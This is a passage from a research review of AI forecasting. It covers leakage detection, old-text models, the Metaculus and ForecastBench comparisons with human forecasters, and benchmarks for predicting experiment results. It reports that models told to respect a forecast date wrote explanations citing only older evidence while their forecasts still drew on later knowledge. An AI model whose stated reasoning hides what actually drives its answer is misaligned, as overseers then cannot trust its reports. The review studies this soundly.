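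One possible reference is the cutoff itself. Honest knowledge should fade gradually as questions move away from it, whereas memorised answers stop there, so a sudden jump in error at the cutoff points to leakage. Examiners can also use a control model that has seen none of the answers. If honest performance fades at the same rate in both models, then

inflation = (rise in the tested model's error) − (rise in the control's error)

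where both rises are from questions before the tested model's cutoff to questions after it. If its error rises by 0.06 and the control's by 0.04, leakage accounts for 0.02, and the examiner can add that back to the error on the earlier questions. The choice of control matters a great deal. For one Qwen model, a well-matched control showed no significant leakage, while the much weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo raised the estimate to 0.055.

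Zhang and Stadie planted leakage to check these methods against a known answer. They further trained two copies of a Qwen model on almost the same text. One copy's text included news-style documents that stated the outcomes of forecasting questions, while the other copy's text included those documents with the outcomes removed. A single document improved the Brier score on its question by about 0.01. With 64 documents, the improvement was 0.063 overall and 0.128 on the hardest fifth of questions. Questions with no planted documents showed no gain.

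The jump in error appeared at the right date, but at 0.052 it was more than twice the true average gain of 0.024. Most of the planted outcomes were "no", so the training also made the model lean towards "no" on later questions and do worse on them. A jump can therefore reveal contamination without accurately measuring how much the contamination helped.

Four leading released models showed no significant jump at their own cutoffs when compared with two control models. GPT-5.5 did show a jump in a separate comparison, which used forecasts that two related OpenAI models had recorded in real time. That jump was 0.078 (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124), but only 60 questions fell before the cutoff, and in the comparison with the control models the jump was 0.034, which was not significant.

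The tests could reliably detect only leakage of about 0.05 to 0.11 or more, so the negative results don't show that the other models are free of leakage. In the test by Li, Li and Cong, the Claude models beat a constant base-rate forecast by 0.024 to 0.033, and leakage large enough to explain that lead could go undetected.

Other checks test directly for memorisation, for instance by measuring whether the exact wording of a test item is unusually familiar to a model. According to Zhang and Stadie, these checks perform close to chance on models trained at full scale. They would also miss leakage if the training data included news of an outcome but not the question itself. Zhang and Stadie's own probe asks each question in many paraphrases and looks for a pattern in the errors. It detected the planted leakage after calibration, but it failed a stability check on released models, and by design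 it can't detect an answer the model has memorised completely.

### Dating the claims in a model's reasoning

Zhang and colleagues look for leakage in the explanation a model gives for its forecast. Software splits the explanation into single claims and, where necessary, searches for the earliest date at which each was public. It then reruns the model with different subsets of the claims to estimate how much each one moved the forecast. This quantity, the claim's Shapley value φ, is the average difference the claim makes when added to the others in every possible order. The leakage share is

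leakage share = (sum of |φ| for claims from after the forecast date) / (sum of |φ| for all claims)

If a forecast relies on three claims weighted 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and only the heaviest is too recent, that claim's share of the total weight is 50%.

They tested three models on 1,942 questions that resolved before the models' cutoffs and 827 that resolved afterwards. When the models were only told to respect the forecast date, the leakage share was 1.0% to 5.2% on the older questions and 0.2% to 0.6% on the newer ones, whose outcomes the models could not have remembered. When the models could also run date-limited searches, the share on the newer questions rose to 16.7% to 18.5%, and nearly all of that must have come from web pages.

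The same team built a system that throws out leaked claims, searches again and bases the final forecast on the claims that pass. For a Qwen model on the older questions, this reduced the leakage share from 13.1% with unchecked search to 1.8%, and the Brier score worsened only from 0.146 to 0.161.

The checks lowered scores more where success depended on hindsight. In one task the model had to rank shares by their returns in the six months from December 2019, using only what people knew at the start, before the pandemic. On a scale where random ranking scores 0.5, it scored 0.724 with unchecked search and 0.613 with the checks. For US Supreme Court cases, where most of the useful evidence is old, the checks lowered the score by only 0.017. Zhang and colleagues regard 0.613 as what an honest analyst could have achieved in 2019. That estimate seems too high, since by their own measure 12% of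 the reasoning behind it still relied on leaked information.

The method is expensive because it requires reruns and searches, and it can date only the claims a model writes down. A model can base its probability on an outcome from its training data while citing only older evidence in its explanation. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, about 98% of the explanations that models wrote under the date instruction did not mention later events, yet their forecasts still benefited from knowledge of those events. Reasoning models mentioned later events least often but had the largest gaps.

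*TEMPO* (2026) describes a way to train models to use only evidence from before a given date. This training reduced leakage from 2–13% to 0.6–3.7% on three prediction tasks. Facts from after that date stay in the model's memory, so they might still influence a forecast without appearing in the reasoning.

### Buffers, archives and unpublished results

The simplest precaution is to leave a gap after the stated cutoff. Paleka and colleagues think a few months might be enough. Starting from the release date is safer because most developers don't change a model's weights after release, though they may still update its instructions. But a later start shortens the period the test can cover. If a model's data end in January and it comes out in May, an examiner working in August has seven months of questions counting from the cutoff and three counting from the release.

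When a test allows search, an archive of pages saved in advance, like the one Wang and colleagues used, keeps out later edits. The forecasting company FutureSearch also uses saved pages but, as El Lahib and colleagues note, ranks them with live Google results, so later events can affect which pages come first. A plain keyword search or an older ranking model would avoid this but may find worse material. An archive also can't include old versions of pages that nobody saved at the time.

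Unpublished research results are hard to collect in large numbers. With the 35 that Wen and colleagues used, an accuracy score has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. Researchers often leave an experiment unpublished because it disappointed them, so unpublished results may be unusual, and a model that is pessimistic about every idea could score well. The researchers who ran the experiments may also have talked about them, which could leak the answers.

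### Models trained only on old text

An examiner can train a model only on old text and then ask it about decades of later events. Finance researchers already build such models to keep hindsight out of market forecasts. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces models trained on Polish text from before 1918, lists several families of such models. TiMaGPT consists of twelve English models with cutoffs between 2011 and 2022, all the size of the smallest GPT-2 (2019). ChronoGPT has a version for every year from 1999 to 2024.

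Other models have much earlier training cutoffs. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, on text from before 1913 (*A Language Model from 1913*). Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) presented a model with 13 billion parameters, trained on English text from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*). They hoped to release a GPT-3-level model that summer, but in September *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) still described talkie as one of the largest models of its kind. Fine-tuning a modern model on old books would be cheaper, but Underwood and colleagues argue that this does not remove anachronism, according to *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a paper on a model of classical Chinese.

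So far researchers have tested these models on little that resembles research judgment. Levine and colleagues measured the probability talkie assigned to short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events. The probability fell for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. But unfamiliar words such as "television" could lower it as much as unexpected events could. Luo and colleagues used 2,344 events to test whether their model contained information about its own period and none about later ones.

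Levine and colleagues also tested whether models trained on old text could learn the programming language Python from a few examples. The models solved some problems, but only with one-line programs or small changes to the examples. A closer test of research judgment would be whether a model can arrive at inventions made after its cutoff, such as the helicopter or xerography. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has asked whether a model with a 1911 cutoff could discover general relativity. These tests were still only ideas when talkie came out in April 2026.

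Even these models can contain later knowledge. Levine and colleagues found that an earlier version of talkie clearly contained knowledge of Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and that the current one contains some details of the Second World War and the United Nations. Old books often come with modern introductions, and archives misdate documents, so later text can enter the training data. Modern AI systems transcribe scanned pages more accurately than conventional software but sometimes insert modern facts. Conventional software doesn't insert them, but it makes so many errors that, for the same computing power, a model learns only 30% as well from its transcriptions as from human ones, or about 70% as well after simple cleaning. To make talkie conversational, its developers also had Claude models rate its answers and chat with it, which left some modern traits in its responses.

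The models are also weak by current standards. On the knowledge questions in *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, the conversational version of talkie scored 22.6 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.2. If talkie predicted experiments badly, the cause might be its general weakness. Levine and colleagues plan to use such models to measure how forecasting improves with model size and declines over longer horizons. For that they need models of different sizes, but none has to be as capable as current models.

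## AI track records in forecasting world events

Live forecasting contests avoid most of these problems because nobody knows the outcomes when forecasters submit their predictions. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in one such contest, the Metaculus Cup, according to *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, October 2026). *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that no AI had won the Cup before.

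### The Metaculus tournaments

Each season, people and AI systems compete in the Cup on about fifty questions. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives examples such as who will win an election in Nepal and whether the United States will attack Iran. In spring 2026, people still took the first two places, and a system from the company Preseen came third.

Fifty questions is a small number, and the spring Cup had 1,130 human entrants, so any winner was probably lucky as well as skilled. The ranking also adds up points across questions, which favours entrants who answer nearly all of them. One of Metaculus's own bots ranked 33rd against all the people in the spring Cup, and also 33rd against only the 54 who had answered more than three quarters of the questions, which put it in the lower half of that group. Robert de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*,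 compares the AI systems' recent Cup results to exhibition matches, although he works with Preseen and thinks AI forecasters are now close to the best people.

Metaculus runs a stricter comparison in FutureEval, its series of tournaments for AI systems, where ten professional forecasters answer some of the same questions as the bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the team of professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question from May to August 2026.

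These points are differences in log score. On a yes-or-no question,

bots' head-to-head score = 100 × (ln p_bots − ln p_pros)

where each p is the probability that a team gave to what actually happened. If the professionals gave the outcome 60%, a score of −20 means that the bots gave it about 49%, and a score of −0.26 means that they gave it 59.8%.

Metaculus chooses the bot team by ranking the bots on questions that the professionals don't answer, because ranking them on the shared questions would favour bots that were lucky on those. Of the 297 questions in spring 2026, 99 were shared. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' probabilities, and on numeric questions it is the average of their probability distributions.

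| Season | Bots' average score against the professionals | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| January–April 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| May–August 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

Wilson gives a p-value of 0.935 for the summer gap, which implies the interval in the last row, so either team could be better by about six points. The large change came between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026, and the further improvement in summer could easily be due to chance.

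Metaculus found that in spring the professionals did better than the bots on 64% of the shared questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. If both teams had been equally likely to win each question, the chance of a split that uneven would have been less than 1%. The professionals were therefore probably better on a typical question, but lost most of that advantage in the average score because of a smaller number of bad misses. Individually, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in spring, and four of the ten did so in summer.

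### ForecastBench

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, the psychologist Philip Tetlock's name for a small group of people with unusually good forecasting records. By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41 in a test for a difference in accuracy, and entries from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values of 0.14 to 0.16. These results are compatible with equal skill but don't establish it.

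In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) gives later scores on the Brier Index, where an uninformed forecast earns 50. The typical superforecaster scored 68.9, the best specialised AI system 68.8, ordinary people 62.8, and general-purpose models without special tuning a little over 61. Both of the top scores are closer to 50 than to a perfect score.

AI systems matched superforecasters on data-series questions first, in May. By July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard for these questions. That month, Cassi's system became the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. The institute considers this result more significant because market questions often require judgment about new, one-off events.

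Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes that reading. The institute's examples of market questions include whether Messi will score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record. Both depend heavily on sports or climate databases, so they resemble the data questions. Good Judgment also cites the institute's earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with market prices, which suggests the model copied those prices.

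Copying the market price would help explain why the scores are so close. In Dominus's analysis, Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest to beating the market price, but neither demonstrably beat it. If both stay near the price, they will score about the same regardless of their skill.

FutureEval compares AI with people more fairly than ForecastBench does, because both teams answer the same questions in the same season. ForecastBench has many more questions, but its superforecasters answered theirs in 2024. The institute planned to survey superforecasters again in autumn 2026. On both tests so far, the best AI systems are close to the best people, but neither test has shown that the AI systems are ahead.

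### What the questions ask

The spring FutureEval questions covered topics including business, elections, geopolitics, health, law, space and sport. Two typical questions were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before March 15. All the questions opened between early January and mid-April and resolved by the end of May, so all ran for less than five months.

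ForecastBench includes forecasts up to ten years ahead, but its rankings mostly reflect much shorter-term ones. A new system can enter the preliminary leaderboard about ten days after submitting its forecasts and the main one after 50 days. At that stage, the only data questions with known answers are those about the few weeks after submission.

Over such short periods, a forecaster can do well by finding out how often similar things have happened and then checking the news for reasons to expect something different. The standard prompt for Metaculus's own bots uses this approach, instructing them to state the outcome if nothing changes and to give it extra weight because the world usually changes slowly. For the OpenAI question, that means starting from a strong presumption that a company will not file within a few weeks, and revising it only on specific evidence.

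Finding the evidence can take much work. De Neufville describes how Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one Cup question and followed Vatican newsletters for another about the Pope's travel. He estimates that a language model can do a week's worth of his research and analysis in half an hour.

### The model, its tools and averaging

To compare the models themselves, Metaculus gave 65 bots the same prompt. GPT-5.1 on a high reasoning setting came first, averaging 11.3 points against the others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed with 8.9, and GPT-5.2, also on a high setting, with 8.6. Most of these averages could be off by three or four points, so the order at the top is uncertain, and newer models were not clearly better forecasters.

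The choice of search tool seems to matter less. Eleven of the bots used DeepSeek-R1 with different search setups, and Metaculus found no differences in performance beyond noise, though this does not show that a bot could forecast well without news.

Averaging forecasts helps up to a point. In spring, the best single bot scored −4.5 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Larger teams did worse because they included weaker bots. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, far below the ten best. Selecting good bots and combining their forecasts therefore explains some of the near-parity between the bot and professional teams, although the professionals' team also benefited from averaging.

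The system built around a model has also become more important. In early 2025, a simple Metaculus bot running OpenAI's o1 model won the bot tournament. In spring 2026, for the first time, none of the simple bots reached the top ten. The spring 2026 winner, GreeneiBot2, runs several news and research services in parallel, asks models for forecasts and combines the results of multiple runs. Metaculus does not know which of these features, if any, helped it win.

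Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general-purpose models are about six months behind the specialised systems. On that estimate, a developer could wait half a year for a better model instead of building the tools. The gap also means that a specialised system's good tournament record does not carry over to its underlying model when someone asks that model for advice in a chat window.

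### How far ahead people can forecast

People are not good at forecasting years ahead, which limits what an AI shows by matching the best of them over a few months. In the 1980s, Tetlock began collecting checkable political and economic predictions from experts. He reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that the experts did barely better than random guessing. *Superforecasting* (2015), by Tetlock and Dan Gardner, describes people who do much better, but it also reports that the earlier experts' accuracy fell towards chance about five years out.

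Forecasting accuracy falls faster with time on some subjects than on others. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts that people had made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. They chose two subjects that change rarely, the spread of nuclear weapons and the borders of states, to give forecasters a reasonable chance. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy fell faster with time on subjects where specialists had no advantage even over shorter periods.

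This is some evidence that short-range results can indicate where longer-range skill exists. But it comes from two slow-moving subjects, and AI research moves quickly. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes a much larger study, of about a million resolved questions on four forecasting platforms. Collective forecasts generally matched the rates at which events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. Forecast horizons ranged from hours to years, so the overall result is only weak evidence of how accurate the longest forecasts were.

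### Forecasting and research judgment

Forecasting arguably exercises some of the skills a researcher needs. Harford observes that experts and language models are both good at justifying themselves plausibly, and scoring their predictions is a check on this. A good forecaster has to find relevant evidence, weigh it when it conflicts and admit how much remains uncertain, as a researcher does when interpreting an ambiguous result. Metaculus' *FutureEval* describes forecasting as a test of "information retrieval, world modeling, judgment under uncertainty". Whether it also tests an AI's willingness to report its real beliefs is a separate question.

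De Neufville thinks the AI systems succeed even though their judgment is generally worse than people's, because judgment matters less in forecasting than he used to believe. People often rely on it because a full analysis would take too long, but an AI can do the analysis. If he is right, a system could match the professionals through speed and thoroughness while remaining worse at the part of forecasting that resembles research judgment.

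The results fit his explanation fairly well. AI systems caught up on ForecastBench's data questions before its market questions. In the spring FutureEval, the bot team beat the professionals by 3.5 points on numeric questions but lost by 2.5 points on yes-or-no questions and 5.0 on multiple-choice questions. The FutureEval pattern could easily be chance, though, because it included only 21 numeric and nine multiple-choice questions.

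Research decisions also require conditional forecasts, which most tournament questions do not. A group head choosing between two interpretability programmes needs to know what will happen *if* the team works on each. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to expect gradual improvement but think AI systems are still behind top superforecasters on these questions. Even a good conditional forecast may not settle the decision. Some programmes may succeed more often because they attract the strongest researchers, which would not show that an average team would do better by switching to one of them.

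The institute is using *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game, to test whether AI systems can separate cause from correlation. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows, which they can't do with a research programme.

Forecasters have a poor record on AI progress, the subject most relevant to an AI research group's decisions. According to Alexander, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In summer 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year, and AI did solve one. A single 5% event proves little, and some experts doubt that forecasts about AI have a special problem. But repeated underestimates are harder to attribute to luck, and a habit of expecting the world to change slowly would produce them.

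## Predicting the results of experiments

A question about an experiment calls for a conditional forecast of what happens if a team does something, such as training a network in a certain way or giving a certain drug to mice. A team has already done it, so the answer is known. Because these questions are about the results of a team's actions, they are closer to a research group's own decisions than questions about elections are.

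In BrainBench (2024), an early test of this kind, models read two versions of a neuroscience abstract, one with altered results, and had to pick the original. Wen and colleagues consider this easy because even a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, gets more than 80% right. Test designers now usually give models only a description of the experiment, without the results.

### Choosing the better of two ideas

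Wen and colleagues took pairs of ideas from conference papers and counted the idea that did better on more benchmarks as the winner. Their test set had 1,585 pairs in the conference version and 1,750 in the copy that another team used in 2026. Their system combines GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025 that they fine-tuned (trained further) on 6,000 pairs with known winners, with an agent that searches for related papers and passes on what it finds. The system picked the winner in 77% of the test pairs. Off-the-shelf models such as o3 did no better than random guessing, even with the same search agent.

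The comparison with people covers only 45 pairs about language processing. The majority votes of the 25 researchers were right on 22 of them (48.9%), and the system was right on 29 (64.4%). A simple test that treats the two sets of answers as independent gives a p-value of about 0.13, so the gap could be due to chance. The 77% comes from a broader set of pairs that no person attempted, so it isn't comparable to the researchers' 48.9%.

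In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan show that a much smaller model can learn the same task. They collected 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards and trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, on about nine tenths of them. Training raised its accuracy on the other 869 pairs from 20% to 77.1%, while GPT-5, without special training, scored 61.1%. The study had no human baseline.

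Mule and colleagues also did not separate training and test pairs by date, so any of the models could have read the papers behind the test. They think memorisation is unlikely to explain the results, because a model would have to remember how two methods compared on a particular leaderboard, and untrained models did badly. They did build a second test from papers published in 2024 or later in other fields, such as speech synthesis. The best trained version scored 49.1% on this test, and GPT-5 scored 46.0%. The drop from 77% could come from the later dates, but the fields were also new to the trained model, and the second test included pairs with nearly equal scores, which the first had left out. Only 52 pairs came entirely from 2025 papers. One trained version got 30 of them right and GPT-5 got 25, a difference too small to mean much.

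The chance level for all these scores depends on how consistently a model answers. Like Wen's team, Mule and colleagues marked a pair wrong if the model's answer changed when the order of the ideas was swapped. Coin flips would therefore score 25%, but a model that picked the same idea in both orders, without any insight into which was better, would score 50%. Mule and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 with the search agent but no fine-tuning scored 51.4% on the pairs from Wen's team. It may have answered consistently with no insight, but it would also have scored 51.4% if it had been consistent on three quarters of the pairs and right on 69% of those. Calling its performance "no better than random guessing" may therefore be too harsh. For GPT-5, Mule and colleagues report consistency and accuracy separately. On their own pairs, it was consistent 89% of the time and right on 69% of the consistent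 pairs.

### One pair from start to score

One of their published examples concerns the goal of training image classifiers on data with some wrong labels. The benchmark, CIFAR-10N, consists of small pictures in ten classes, and the errors come from the people who labelled them. The question gives this goal and describes two methods, without their names or results.

In the first method, two networks train side by side. Each selects the pictures on which its error is smallest, since their labels are more likely to be correct, and the other network learns from those. The networks keep a smaller share of the pictures as training goes on. The second method uses a single network and a table of how often people mistake each class for another. It multiplies the network's predicted probabilities by this table before comparing them with the labels, which lets the network learn the true classes from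 faulty labels.

To find the winner, Mule and colleagues rescale every score on the leaderboard:

rescaled score = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

Suppose accuracy on the leaderboard ranges from 80% to 95%, and the two methods being compared score 91% and 88%. Their rescaled scores are 0.73 and 0.53. If the standard deviation of all the rescaled scores is 0.2, the methods are one standard deviation apart, which puts the pair in the hardest of three difficulty groups. Mule and colleagues keep only pairs whose gap is close to one, two or three standard deviations.

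The model then reads the goal and the two descriptions, writes out its reasoning and names a winner. It does this again with the descriptions swapped, and the pair counts as right if the model names the two-network method both times. In the published example, the trained model correctly chose that method.

However, its reasoning was wrong. It claimed that the two-network method learns from all the data throughout training, while the other method learns only from clean data. According to the descriptions, nearly the opposite is true, because the two-network method discards a growing share of the pictures and the other method trains on every label, including the faulty ones. The scoring rule gives this answer the same credit as one based on a correct understanding of both methods.

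### Predicting the size of a result

*Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (Park, Mendes and colleagues, 2025) tests whether forecasters can predict a numerical score, rather than only which of two ideas is better. Its dataset, EvalCast, contains 2,290 descriptions of benchmarks and test conditions. For each one, a forecaster predicts the score from 0 to 100 that GPT-4 or GPT-4o received. The correct answer is the score in a published paper.

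GPT-5's predictions missed by 14.8 points on average for papers from 2025, after its training cutoff. Always guessing the average score would have missed by 23.0. For papers from 2023 and 2024, its average miss was 14.7, so possibly having read the results does not seem to have helped it much. Park and colleagues also had it forecast 79 results from new papers that search engines had not yet indexed. It missed by 15.0 points, or 14.1 with web search. In the main test, they had dropped GPT-5's built-in search after finding that the search made about 70% of the source papers identifiable.

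Seven doctoral students made 20 predictions each and missed by 19.6 points, only slightly better than guessing the average (21.7). GPT-5 did better on the same questions, but seven students is a small sample, and a miss of 14 or 15 points is still large for anyone deciding whether a benchmark will be too easy. The descriptions also come from finished papers, which contain details that a researcher planning a benchmark may not have settled yet.

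Most of these results are for models from 2025. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) ran their own experiments to test much newer models. They took eight old competitions from Kaggle, a site for data-science contests, and wrote a middling solution for each. Three models then proposed and carried out 288 changes. For half of the changes, the models were told to suggest something that a competent researcher might try in good faith but that would make the score worse. Five models saw the code and the proposed change, and predicted the new score. The analysis covered 269 changes, because some runs failed and some predictions were missing.

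To compare competitions, Bansal and colleagues divided each change in score by the standard deviation of the changes in that competition. They fitted a line that estimates the predicted change from the actual change. R² is the share of variation that the line accounts for. The last column of the table is R² divided by the slope, which equals the slope of a line that estimates the actual change from the predicted change.

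| Model | R² | Slope | Direction right | Actual change per unit predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 82% | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 78% | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 76% | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 72% | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 69% | 0.62 |

Always predicting a worse score would have given the right direction at most about 57% of the time, so all five models had some predictive skill. Under a simple statistical model with normally distributed results, the change a forecaster ranks highest yields, on average, a fraction √R² of the gain from the best change. That fraction is 70% for Opus 5.5 and 36% for Kimi K3.

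When a change had a large effect, the models usually predicted a smaller one. Bansal and colleagues conclude from the slopes that every model underestimates how much changes matter, but any forecaster with incomplete information would show this pattern. An ideal forecaster, which always predicts the average outcome given what it knows, would have a slope equal to its R², and each of the five models has a slope higher than its R². When Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of one unit, the actual improvement averaged about 0.8, so someone choosing experiments by its predictions should expect slightly smaller improvements than predicted.

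Nobody had run these experiments before, so the outcomes could not have leaked. But the competitions are old and public, and the models were probably trained on discussions of what worked in them. Scores also varied widely between competitions, with GPT-6 Astra's R² at 0.81 on one and 0.02 on another. Bansal and colleagues ran each change only once, for 15 minutes at most, and did not test any people.

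Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied larger experiments in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*. They collected 2,653 records from nine research set-ups, several of them for training language models from scratch. The experiments used a total of 171,862 hours on H100 processors. The researchers then had Claude Opus 5 predict the gain from changes whose results they withheld, and measured the rank correlation between predicted and actual gains, which is 1 if the two orders agree perfectly and around 0 if they are unrelated. Across five set-ups, the correlation averaged 0.51 when they gave the model only the set-up and the proposed change, and 0.77 when they also gave it access to records of other experiments in the same set-up.

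In one set-up with 13 models, the worst model with records (a correlation of 0.64) did better than the best without them (0.62). Extra reasoning helped far less than records did. Raising Opus 5 from its low to its maximum reasoning setting improved the correlation from 0.61 to 0.65, while giving it the records at the low setting improved it to 0.89. Records from other set-ups also helped, though less. Across five set-ups for training language models, records from the other four raised the average correlation from 0.63 to 0.73. *TasteVal* (2026) also includes a test of predicting experiments' scores, in which models closed half the gap between the error of a naive guess and the smallest possible error.

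### Experiments in physics, chemistry and biology

Machine-learning experiments are a favourable case for prediction, because models were trained on a huge amount of code and many papers about similar systems. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) has 405 questions based on physics, chemistry and biology papers that appeared after March 31, 2025. Specialists spent 7,380 hours separating the experiments' set-ups from their outcomes. About 40% of the questions are multiple-choice, and 28% have numerical answers, which must fall within a range set by an expert. The rest are free-response, and a language model marks the answers against an expert's list of criteria. Models had no web access.

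The 15 models scored between 14% and 26%. Experts answering in their own subfields, three quarters of them with doctorates, scored about 20%. If each multiple-choice question had one right answer among three or four, random guessing on those questions alone would give 10% to 13% overall. Gemini 3 Pro leads Scale AI's *SciPredict* leaderboard with 25.3%, but the leaderboard includes no model released after December 2025. The scores are therefore about a year old and may not hold for current models.

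People were much better than models at telling which questions they could answer. Sehwag and colleagues asked both experts and models to rate how feasible it was to predict each outcome without running the experiment. Experts got about 5% right when they rated prediction infeasible and about 80% right when they rated it very feasible. Models got about 20% right whatever rating they gave. But models did better on the questions that experts rated feasible, so people could use their own ratings to decide when to rely on a model. In EvalCast, by contrast, GPT-5's own confidence was somewhat informative. On the 23 new results it was most confident about, its average miss fell from 14.1 points to 9.3.

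In SciPredict, background facts chosen by experts raised the models' accuracy by about three points. Most models did worse with background notes they wrote themselves than with no notes.

*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader test, CUSP. It covers 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026, drawn from *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell*, popular AI papers and AI leaderboards. Software turned them into 17,429 questions of four types: whether an advance will happen by a certain date, which approach will achieve it, how the AI model being tested would achieve it, and when it will appear. One advance, reported in December 2025, is the discovery that certain compounds can strengthen pain relief from morphine and fentanyl in mice without worsening the effects on breathing and the heart. GPT-5.4,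 the newest of the six models tested, predicted that this would not happen by December 2025, chose the wrong mechanism and put the discovery in November 2029.

For advances after each model's cutoff, GPT-5.4 picked the right approach from four options 79% of the time. When asked whether an advance would happen, the six models scored between 45% and 53%, compared with 50% for guessing. They were also overconfident on these questions, with an average gap between stated confidence and accuracy of 16 to 31 percentage points, compared with about 3 for GPT-5.4 on the multiple-choice questions.

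The cutoff made little difference. GPT-5.4 scored only 1.2 points lower on yes-or-no questions about advances after its cutoff than on those about earlier advances, and 3.8 points lower on multiple-choice questions. Wu and colleagues infer that access to an event in training explains little of the performance. But if a model scores at chance on yes-or-no questions even about advances it could have read about, its low score on later ones may have little to do with forecasting.

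Some of the trouble may come from errors in the answer key. The software creates questions whose answer is "no" by altering a real finding, for example by asking whether compounds of the same type will fail to strengthen pain relief. That answer is correct only if nobody shows the altered result, but one paper's finding does not rule out a different result with a different compound.

All six models predicted that advances would come later than they did, by a median of 4 to 26 months. The choice of events exaggerates this error, because CUSP includes only advances that had happened by March 2026. Suppose each of many possible advances is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next four years. A good forecaster would guess two years for all of them. If a test keeps only those that arrive in the first six months, they take three months on average, and the forecaster looks 21 months too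 late. Removing this bias requires choosing the advances beforehand and waiting, which Wu and colleagues have begun to do. In one such question, all the models were too late in predicting when an AI agent would score 83% on a test of computer use, which happened in May 2026. The models may therefore tend to predict advances too late, but it is unclear by how much.

The researchers also compared people with a model on 100 AI advances, giving both the same background material. People were right on 73% of the yes-or-no questions and 67% of the multiple-choice ones, while the model scored 52.5% and 40%. But the model was GPT-4o, from 2024. Many of the events had also already happened when the people answered, so the researchers had to rely on participants to skip anything they recognised.

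CUSP also casts some doubt on SciPredict's control for leakage. Wu and colleagues list GPT-5.4's cutoff as August 2025. If the slightly older GPT-5.2 has a similar cutoff, it could have trained on some of the papers behind SciPredict, which all appeared after March 2025. GPT-5.2's score of 20.6% doesn't suggest that this helped.

### What a high score shows

A model might predict experimental results well because it understands what causes them, because it knows which kinds of method usually win, or because it picks up cues in how people describe the winner. All three can produce a correct answer, but they would not work equally well on a new kind of problem.

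To search systematically for misleading cues, Wen and colleagues showed a language model small groups of ideas that their system had preferred or rejected, and asked how the groups differed. This produced 289 usable cues, such as an idea being more specialised or more mathematical. The system's accuracy averaged 81.3% when a cue pointed to the winning idea and 68.5% when it pointed to the losing one. The system therefore seems to benefit from such cues without depending on any one of them. Its accuracy was lowest when the losing idea was more complex or more specialised.

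In both collections of idea pairs, the descriptions may contain clues from hindsight. Software extracted them from finished papers, whose authors knew which method had won and may have described it more carefully. Mule and colleagues had a language model reword the winning ideas, and accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that their models don't depend on particular phrases. But the rewording kept every technical detail, so it could not remove any advantage that came from the amount of detail. One of their trained versions was right 77% of the time when the winner had the longer description and 65% when the loser did.

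When the two ideas in a test pair came from different years, the newer one won 72% of the time. Always choosing the newer idea, and guessing when the years were the same, would score about 67%, more than GPT-5's 61%. The descriptions contain no dates, but a model can often tell an older technique from a newer one. The best trained model was right on 85% of the pairs that the newer idea won and 70% of those the older idea won. If it had only tried to pick the newer idea, it would have got nearly all of the second group wrong. For ideas from the same year it was right 65% of the time, which is probably the fairest measure of how well it predicts results when it can't rely on one idea being newer.

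Mule and colleagues regard the preference for newer methods as a legitimate lesson about progress in the field. That is reasonable for predicting leaderboards, but the preference would not have helped the group head choose between two interpretability programmes, since both were current and neither kind had a long record of successes and failures.

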